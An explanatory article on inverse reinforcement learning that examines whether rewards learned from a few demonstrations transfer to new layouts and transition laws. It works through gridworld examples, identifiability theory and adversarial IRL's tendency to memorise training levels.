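# Learning rewards from few demonstrations: do they hold up in varied environments?

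## What is reward learning, and what makes an environment varied?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers a task's goal from behaviour, or from judgements about behaviour, instead of having someone write it down. The result is a reward model, a learned function that scores states or actions in place of the unknown true reward. An agent then trains to get a high score. Engineers use reward learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind needs more terms and a lot of tuning, while recordings of drivers who merge well already exist.

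Such recordings tend to come from only a few places, like one stretch of road, one kitchen or a handful of game levels. The question is whether a reward learned there still favours the right behaviour elsewhere.

### States, rewards and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually on a problem modelled as a Markov decision process. A gridworld of five rows of five squares illustrates the parts of this process. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end of the same row, and the centre square is lava.

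A *state* is everything that matters about the present situation, here the agent's square and the layout around it. An *action* is a step up, down, left or right. The *transition law* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; on a dry floor the agent simply lands where it stepped. The *reward* is a number for each step: +10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, −10 for entering lava, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

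G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight through the lava reaches the goal in four steps and gets a return of −1.71. An agent that goes around takes six steps and gets 5.90, the highest possible return here. *Regret* is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, so the agent that walks through the lava has a regret of 7.61. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) define regret this way in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and test their method on a similar grid, where the learner must learn how bad mud, water and lava are.

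This first grid is layout A. In layout B, lava fills the top three squares of the middle column, so the only lava-free way past is below it. Layout C has the same lava as A, but the goal is directly below the start. A fourth variant keeps the map of layout A but changes the transition law by making the floor icy, so a step sometimes slides sideways.

### From demonstrations to a reward

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal and found that it is large. It includes rewards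 that differ only by potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. To choose among these rewards, they preferred one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible.

For some purposes the choice hardly matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. But this result covers only the environment in which the expert acted.

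Real experts also make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfection will twist the reward to explain every slip. The usual fix is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the return the expert would get under reward r by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. β measures the expert's competence. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy. In the square just to the left of the lava in layout A, going up or down around the lava has a Q of 6.56, stepping back left has 5.31, and stepping into the lava has −1.90. Under this model, the expert steps into the lava on about one in 11,000 visits to that square when β = 1, and on about 13 percent of visits when β = 0.1.

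Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a likelihood of this kind to turn demonstrations into a probability distribution over rewards. Start with a prior P(r), the belief held before seeing anything, and apply Bayes' rule to the demonstrations D:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

Suppose a learner is given the goal's location and assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that lava carries a penalty of 10 and that lava is harmless. It then observes the expert go up from that same square. With β = 1, this move has a probability of 0.44 under the first hypothesis and 0.13 under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 77 percent. A second such move raises it to 92 percent. The two moves barely help distinguish a penalty of 10 from a penalty of 100, since a competent expert avoids the lava in either case.

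An agent can act on such a distribution by averaging the rewards and planning for the result. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises the expected loss when the environment's transition law is known. Outside a few special cases, the posterior can't be computed exactly, so practical methods approximate it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same likelihood and applies Bayes' rule in the same way. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a closely related method, maximum-entropy IRL, which matches the demonstrated behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called a later version the most popular formulation at the time. Adversarial methods, which train the reward to distinguish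 the expert's behaviour from the agent's, came later still.

Researchers who use the Boltzmann model usually take β as known, as Bajgar and colleagues do. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert has stopped exploring and follows a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that the model describes someone who fails to optimise fully, not someone who is still learning. A method that treats a beginner's early attempts as an expert's noisy choices can therefore infer the wrong reward.

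### Why not just copy the expert?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to take the action the expert took, without learning a reward. It is simpler and needs no further trial and error. Suppose the expert in layout A steps up, goes right along the second row and then down to the goal, and a clone learns those moves square by square. In layout B the same moves lead through lava, for a regret of 8.10. In layout C the clone goes to the far side of the grid and earns nothing, when one step down would have earned 10.

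An agent that had instead learned "the goal is good, lava is bad" could plan a new route in each layout. This is the standard argument for IRL. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi give Russell's reason, which is that even a small change in the transition law, such as more noise, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays as valid as before. On the icy floor, lava is as bad as it was, but the best path should now stay farther from it.

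The argument is sound for the true reward. Whether it holds for a learned reward depends on what the learner picked up, and the form of the reward model strongly affects this. A common choice is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures some property of the state. If the features are tile types, the weights can apply to any layout made of those tiles. If they are coordinates, the learner may conclude that the right end of the middle row has a reward of 10, which fits every demonstration in A and B but is useless in C. So cloning and IRL can fail for the same reason, and IRL also requires training a new policy on the learned reward before the reward can be used.

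### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate and easy to recognise, a backflip by a simulated robot for instance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They fitted a reward to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise choices into scores:

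P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. The prediction depends only on the difference between them, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. In layout A, the path around the lava totals 10 and the path through it totals 0, so the predicted chance of preferring the detour is 99.995 percent. People are not that reliable however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance of a random answer.

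The formula is still widely used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model from it, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it, along with a variant for ranked lists, to train a simulated robot arm.

A comparison also fits the Boltzmann model, but with fewer options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a comparison as a noisy choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a noisy choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Their example is a grid with a rug. Preferring the path around the rug to the path across it rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but if both paths reach the goal, the choice gives no information about the goal. Demonstrating the path around the rug does give information about the goal, because the person could have gone elsewhere.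 One demonstration therefore tends to rule out more rewards than one comparison does. But comparisons can include bad behaviour, which a good expert never shows.

### Levels, seeds and held-out tests

Layouts A, B and C are drawn by hand, but procedural generation can produce thousands of environments. A program uses a number, the *seed*, to determine the layout, the placement of objects and often the artwork. Each seed fixes one *level*, and levels rarely repeat, so researchers can train on some seeds and test on others. A *held-out environment* is a level or transition law that was not used in learning.

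Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle in between is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for 256 million time steps each, then measured how often the agents succeeded on levels they had never met. These are the results for the better of the two neural networks in the main experiment:

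| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |
| unlimited | 98% | 98% |

The smaller network reached only 88 percent on unseen levels after training on 16,000.

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the exercise to sixteen games, the Procgen benchmark. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents began to generalise at 500 to 1,000 levels. In another experiment, agents that trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several, but testing them in random order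 showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These figures come from older networks trained from scratch, so they don't measure what current systems need. They are also for learning policies, and a reward might take far fewer levels to learn. In CoinRun, for example, an agent has to learn to time jumps over many kinds of obstacles, while the reward depends only on touching a coin. But the coin is always at the far right, so a few demonstrations fit "go right" as well as "touch the coin", and learning the right reward might not take fewer levels after all. Procgen also varies what is in a level much more than how the world responds to an action, so success there is weak evidence that a method would work on icy floors or on a robot with a different arm.

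### Where generalisation can fail

An agent with a learned reward can do badly in a new level for two reasons. The reward model may misjudge the level, as when it still rewards reaching the right-hand side in layout C. Or the reward may be right and the policy may fail anyway, as in CoinRun, where agents trained on the true reward in 100 levels still failed a third of unseen levels. A policy can also competently pursue another goal that happened to coincide with the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. More demonstrations in new layouts may repair a bad reward model, but they do little for an agent that has the right reward and lacks a skill it needs, such as jumping.

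Watching the agent that trained alongside the reward model is a poor way to tell which of these has happened. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a retraining test instead. They froze the learned reward, trained a new, randomly initialised agent on it, and scored that agent by the true reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they increased the original agent's training from one million steps to eight million while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The original agent did better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. They suspect that the comparisons had come to cover mostly good running, so the reward model gave little useful guidance to an untrained agent.

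For varied environments, the natural test is to train a new agent on the learned reward in the held-out levels themselves, so that an old policy's habits cannot affect the score. A second agent is trained there in the same way on the true reward for comparison. If it succeeds where the first one fails, the learned reward is at fault. If both fail, the levels may be too hard for the training algorithm. Scoring behaviour is also more informative than comparing the two reward functions numerically because, as Arora and Doshi point out, rewards that agree almost everywhere can still produce very different behaviour. However, this scoring requires the true reward, which is known in a game or simulator. For a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen it is not known, which is why demonstrations were collected.

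## Why can flawless demonstrations leave the reward undetermined?

After the learner watched the expert avoid the lava twice in layout A, the probability that lava is harmful rose to 92 percent, and more demonstrations would raise it further. But even unlimited flawless demonstrations would leave some doubts, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour in one environment. Those rewards can lead to different behaviour when the layout or the transition law changes, which is when a learned reward is supposed to be useful.

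### Rewards that fit everything the expert does

A constant reward is consistent with any expert's demonstrations. If every step earns zero, for example, all policies are equally good, including the expert's. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the expert's policy from the alternatives, partly to avoid constant rewards.

Other wrong rewards are harder to dismiss. Suppose the learner knows that the reward in layout A is a weighted sum of two features, g for reaching the goal and l for entering lava. With γ = 0.9, the six-step path around the lava returns 0.59g and the four-step path through it returns 0.73g + 0.9l. A perfect expert goes around only if

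0.59g ≥ 0.73g + 0.9l, which means l ≤ −0.154g

With g = 10, any lava penalty above 1.54 explains the detour. The true penalty is 10, but penalties of 2 and 1,000 explain the detour equally well.

Each inequality of this kind cuts the space of weights in two and keeps one side, a half-space. The *feasible reward set* is what remains after all the cuts. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write it as all weight vectors w for which

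w · (μ(s, a*) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every alternative action b

Here a* is the expert's action, and μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert's policy. Zero weights always satisfy the inequalities, so the set always contains the constant reward.

In layout D, lava fills the top four squares of the middle column. The safe path takes eight steps and returns 4.78. An agent that learned a lava penalty of 2 also values that path at 4.78, but it values the path through the lava at 5.49, so it crosses the lava. Its true return is −1.71, a regret of 6.49. Perfect demonstrations in layout A could not have ruled out that penalty, however many there were, but one in layout D would have, because the longer detour is optimal only if the penalty is at least 2.79.

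### Potential shaping

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. Most of the theory therefore assumes an *entropy-regularised* expert, who maximises the reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for unpredictable choices. Its policy resembles the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/λ, except that Q now includes the future bonuses. Such an expert takes every action some of the time. It would act uniformly at random if the reward were constant, so any other behaviour rules out a constant reward.

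Potential shaping survives even this. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) added at the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that arrives with the second, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect its starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change preserves the optimal policy in every Markov decision process.

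That sounds harmless, and it is if the reward model scores the next state that actually occurs. But many reward models score only the state and the action. The shaping term then has to use an average over next states, computed with the transition law T of the demonstrations:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The old transition law is now part of the reward. For example, let Φ be the best return available from each square of layout A. In the square just left of the lava, the shaped reward is then 0 for going up or down, −1.25 for stepping back and −8.46 for stepping into the lava. Across the whole grid, optimal moves earn zero and all others earn less. Since zero is the maximum, the actions that were optimal under the old law remain optimal under *any* transition law, so this reward encodes the old behaviour, much as a behavioural clone does. If the controls are rewired so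 that "up" moves the agent right, the agent can walk into the lava and still earn the maximum reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that explains an entropy-regularised expert's policy π in a given environment:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) + v(s)

The function v can be anything, and each choice gives exactly one reward. For example, a grid of 25 squares with four actions has 100 reward values to find. The action probabilities in each square sum to one, so the policy gives only 75 independent numbers. This leaves 25 undetermined, which correspond to the values of v in each square. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π, where π is the expert's policy.

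Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond small grids to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the reward is also undetermined in places the expert never goes.

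### What a second environment adds

A shaping term depends on the transition law, so a term that has no effect under one law usually changes behaviour under another. Cao and colleagues used this to prove a result about two experts who share a reward but face different transition laws or discount factors. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments have no shaping terms in common except constants.

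The leftover constant is harmless only if the task never ends early. In layout A, a bonus of 2 per step would make wandering forever worth 20, more than the 15.3 for reaching the goal. The theory avoids this problem by using endless tasks, or by treating a finished episode as a state that keeps giving reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, write the two transition laws as matrices T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ, place I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, and stack the results for all actions. The stack has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

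rank = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of independent columns. It falls short of the full 2|S| by one because of the constant, and by one more for each shaping term that can't be detected in either environment.

The condition often holds. It held in all 100 runs with randomly generated transition laws on 18 states, and in a gridworld of 100 squares where a move went to a random neighbouring square 20 percent of the time for one expert and 40 percent for the other. In that grid, two experts with different discount factors were enough even with the same transition law.

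No number of experts can identify the reward when the state includes something that the agent can't influence and that evolves by itself, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with a changing wind. Adding experts who faced different winds narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts. More experts didn't narrow it further, and the reward was still not identified. Under a new wind distribution, an agent trained on the learned reward still did as well as one trained on the true reward.

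A learned reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward that fits two experts is guaranteed to work in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This condition is more useful than full identification for anyone with a particular deployment in mind, but checking it requires knowing the new environment's transition law.

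### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends on where the agent is, not on what it does there. Adding a shaping term then violates this assumption unless the term has the same value for every action. Adversarial IRL methods have also used this restriction.

Cao and colleagues worked out when a single expert's behavior is enough to identify the reward. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The difference in their values can then be inferred from how often the expert chooses one over the other. If the transitions are deterministic and chains of these links connect all the states, the expert's behavior identifies the reward up to a constant.

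Suppose an agent moves on a chessboard, and every move takes it from a white square to a black one or back. It always chooses between squares of the same colour, so we can't tell from its choices how the rewards of white and black squares compare. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from every black one leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Letting the agent stand still would fix this, because it could then choose between a white square and a black one.

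The restriction also has to be true. If some actions use more fuel than others, there may be no state-only reward that fits the expert's behavior. Assuming known features is less restrictive. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. With 400 states, the rank was 552, but identification needed 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, data from two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

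### A reward with the wrong sign

All these conditions assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. A finite set of demonstrations gives only estimates, and a tiny error in those estimates can change a rank. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how bad the result can be with an example small enough to work through by hand.

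The example has two states and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and half of all episodes start in each state. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action the expert takes. In the second expert's environment, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, so that each step in state 1 earns −1.

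In the first world, actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random under either reward and the wrong reward fits perfectly. In the second, only the choice in state 0 matters. With β = 0.1, the expert takes action 1 there 52.4 percent of the time, and the wrong reward predicts 47.6 percent. Under the wrong reward, the expert's policy in this second world scores only about 0.013 below the best policy, so the expert looks almost optimal in both worlds.

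The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so the error would be detectable if the policies were known exactly. When they are estimated from samples, reliably distinguishing a probability of 52.4 percent from one of 47.6 percent takes roughly 1,700 observed choices in state 0. At β = 0.01, detecting the error takes about 190,000.

Now the agent moves to a third world. State 1 is permanent, and in state 0 the agent can stay with action 0 or move to state 1 with action 1. These are the values under the true reward, including the bonus for unpredictability:

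- In state 1 both actions do the same thing, so any sensible agent picks at random and collects 1 plus a bonus of ln 2 at every step. That is worth (1 + ln 2) / (1 − 0.9) = 16.93.
- From state 0, the best policy moves to state 1 with probability 0.79 at each step. Its value V solves V = ln(exp(0.9V) + exp(0.9 × 16.93)), which gives 15.48.
- The agent with the wrong reward tries to avoid state 1 and moves there with probability only 0.041. Its value W solves W = 0.17 + 0.9 × (0.959W + 0.041 × 16.93), where 0.17 is its bonus. That gives about 5.85.

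Episodes that start in state 1 lose nothing and the other half lose 9.63, so the average loss is about 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula printed in their paper puts the choice in state 1 instead of state 0. That would give a loss of about 1.13, so it is probably a misprint.)

### How different do two environments have to be?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow some error instead of requiring the reward to be identified exactly. They call a learned reward *ε-transferable* to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward earns at most ε less true reward than the best possible policy. A retraining test in a new environment estimates this same loss.

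They also replace the yes-or-no rank condition with *principal angles*. Each possible reward is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The shaping terms of one transition law form a flat subspace through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space. Two laws give two subspaces, and principal angles measure how far the subspaces tilt apart. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. If it is zero, the rank condition fails. If it is very small but not zero, the condition holds, but a little noise is enough to make the learner infer the wrong reward.

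For the two experts above, the second angle is 3.8 degrees at β = 0.1 and 36 degrees at β = 0.75, the largest value possible. At that maximum, the expert takes action 1 in state 0 on 71 percent of visits, while the wrong reward predicts 23 percent, so a couple of dozen visits would be enough to rule it out. At β = 0, the agent's actions don't affect the next state in either world, so the second world adds no information, even though one world mostly leads to state 0 and the other mostly to state 1. A second environment can add information only if actions have different effects there than in the first.

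Their first guarantee covers two experts. If each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then under any transition law at all the loss is at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the form of regularisation. For small angles, making the angle ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times weaker.

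The second guarantee needs only one expert but covers only similar transition laws. The loss is at most

ε = (2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old law and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. More demonstrations shrink the first term and have no effect on the second.

These bounds are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a real task needs. With the numbers from the two-state example, the first formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁷. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case, but their experiment supports the trend the bounds predict. Two experts crossed a gridworld, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds increased the second angle, and the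 learned reward then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the controls switched around.

### One layout and every kind of feedback

Larian and colleagues prove that feedback from a single environment can leave the reward undetermined even when a person also compares or corrects trajectories. Their theorem concerns two environments with the same features and the same true weights. If trajectories in the second can differ in some combination of features that never varies in the first, then even unlimited perfect feedback from the first cannot rule out a wrong reward that feedback from the second would.

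The proof constructs that reward by moving the weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, until some preference in the second environment reverses. For instance, if layout A contains no mud, no feedback about layout A can show whether mud is bad.

Ambiguity can also depend on where the cells are placed. Larian and colleagues draw two small gridworlds with the same two kinds of cell, white and grey, and the same true reward, but with the cells and the end point in different places. Every reward that fits the first layout also fits the second, but some rewards that fit the second don't fit the first. A reward learned in the first layout therefore works in both, while one learned in the second can fail in the first. Layouts D and A are related in the same way, since any lava penalty above 2.79 is also above 1.54. Larian and colleagues found the same dependence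 on layout in 200 randomly generated grids.

How quickly the feasible set shrinks also depends on the type of feedback. In the first of the two gridworlds, Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of each type, and demonstrations left the smallest set. Each demonstration adds many constraints at once, while a comparison adds only one. Comparisons caught up after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and emergency stops, where a person halts the agent midway, still left wide sets after 20 queries.

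With unlimited data, the order changes and comparisons leave the smallest set of possible rewards. Comparisons can rank one bad path against another, which demonstrations don't do, and these rankings can be very informative. In layout A, if someone prefers wandering forever to crossing the lava and reaching the goal, the lava penalty is at least 8.1. If the same person prefers crossing the lava and reaching the goal to stepping into lava on the seventeenth step and never reaching the goal, the penalty is at most 10.2, an upper limit that demonstrations in layout A could never provide.

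The proof assumes that at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the other feedback, and that the teacher never errs. Real comparisons are noisier, and randomly chosen ones often add little information. In a second gridworld with lava, Larian and colleagues found that random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. If someone can give only a few answers, demonstrations are probably the better choice, preferably spread over several layouts. The same paper includes an algorithm for choosing those layouts.

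### How far do the results reach?

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the environment has a finite list of states or that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the experts are optimal or close to it, and that the learner knows how noisy they are. None of these conditions holds when a neural network computes the reward from a game's pixels, and the network's greater flexibility is more likely to add ambiguity than to remove it.

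Some recent work deals with the ambiguity by choosing one reward from the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation that only one of the equivalent rewards satisfies, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a least-squares reward and studies how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. This gives the learner a definite target, but that target is not guaranteed to be the expert's real reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows the set by assuming that the reward is sparse or low-rank, which helps if the assumption is true.

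The most direct extension is *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which also describes two other recent approaches. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) looks for a reward that works well whichever candidate is true. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for transferring a reward from one environment to a particular new one, if the demonstrations cover the situations that matter there.

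Villin and colleagues drop that coverage requirement. Their bound on the loss under a new transition law has two parts: a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and a bias from aspects of the reward that none of the training laws reveal. No amount of data from those laws reduces the bias. Their results also cover experts who are not quite optimal or whose noise level the learner has misjudged, but this adds an error proportional to the expert's shortfall. The results still assume finite environments and linear rewards.

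Their experiments show how much the bias can matter. In one, they generated sets of ten transition laws, all about equally different from each other, on 20 states with five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 new laws. IRL's worst loss was 0.03 when the demonstrations rotated through all ten laws and 0.18 when they all came from a single law, slightly worse than the 0.15 of a behavioural clone that learned no reward.

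## Why do few demonstrations teach the level instead of the task?

The ambiguity described in the previous section remains however long the expert plays, but a small set of demonstrations adds a simpler problem. If the expert played ten levels and the agent plays thousands, the easiest way to tell their recordings apart is to recognise the ten levels. A reward learned from that difference depends on which level the agent is playing and hardly at all on how it plays. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial methods, which learn a reward by comparing the expert with the agent.

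### How adversarial IRL works

Adversarial methods alternate between training two networks, the agent and a *discriminator* D, which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent learns to take steps that D attributes to the expert, and D then trains on the agent's new behaviour. This repeats until, ideally, the agent's steps no longer differ from the expert's.

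Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is the simplest version. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) describes a form in which the agent's reward for a step is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The agent therefore earns more for steps that look like the expert's. GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward, because once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is constant and doesn't favour any behaviour.

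Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would outlast the training. Their algorithm, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the agent's own probability of taking action a, which the algorithm can compute, so only f has to be learned. The agent's reward for the step is

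log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s)

The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, so the agent behaves like the entropy-regularised expert from the previous section, with f as its reward.

In layout A, an expert with β = 1 steps up from the square just left of the lava on 44 percent of visits, and an untrained agent does so on 25 percent. If both visit the square equally often, the best possible D for that step is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.25) = 0.64, and the agent's reward is log(0.44 / 0.25), or roughly 0.6. The reward for stepping into the lava, which the expert does about once in 11,000 visits, is −7.9. As the agent's policy approaches the expert's, both rewards shrink to zero, but f converges to the logarithm of the expert's policy.

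Unfortunately, that logarithm is one of the rewards that encode the old transition law and so work much like a clone. AIRL therefore splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are potential shaping, meant to absorb whatever part of f comes from the transition law and leave g as the reward. After training, the user discards h and trains new agents on g.

Fu and colleagues proved that this works under the same conditions as Cao and colleagues' result for state-only rewards, including deterministic transitions and linked states. Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the best return available from each state plus a constant. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the right policy under every transition law, and proved that such a reward can depend only on the state.

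They tested the idea by changing the environment after learning the reward. In a small maze, they moved a wall so that the agent had to go around the other side, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced agents that reached the goal. In the second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". A new agent trained on g learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy carried over from GAIL and 316 for an agent trained on the true reward.

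### Telling expert from agent by counting objects

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best discriminator satisfies

D / (1 − D) = [d_E(s) / d_π(s)] × [π_E(a | s) / π(a | s)]

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the expert and the agent visit state s, and π_E is the expert's policy. The second ratio compares their actions. In a single fixed environment the first ratio also reflects behaviour, because an agent that acts badly ends up in different places. When levels vary, though, the state includes the layout, and the first ratio then also depends on which levels each of them happened to get.

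*Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) illustrates this with a toy generator that places 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, for 60 possible levels. Suppose the expert demonstrates three levels, one with 3 objects and 4 enemies, one with 5 objects and 1 enemy, and one with 7 objects and 2 enemies, while the agent practises on random levels. A discriminator that ignores actions and labels those three combinations "expert" and all others "agent" is right about every demonstration and about 95 percent of the agent's episodes.

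On the three demonstrated levels, the first ratio is 20, which adds about 3 to the reward for every step, good or bad. This is five times the reward for a correct step up in the lava example. On the other 57 levels the expert has no data, so every action gets the same very low score. AIRL's formula allows g to absorb these differences between levels, because g can depend on anything in the state. Once the discriminator classifies almost everything correctly by counting levels, it makes too few errors to learn much about behaviour.

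More demonstrations help only if they cover the range of levels the generator produces. A hundred random demonstrations would cover about 49 of these 60 levels on average, but a real game has so many levels that the expert and the agent would almost never get the same one.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same failure a year earlier with a simulated robot arm. People recorded 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block. An improved version of GAIL learned the task from camera images and scored about 165 out of 200. When two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, it scored about 30. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

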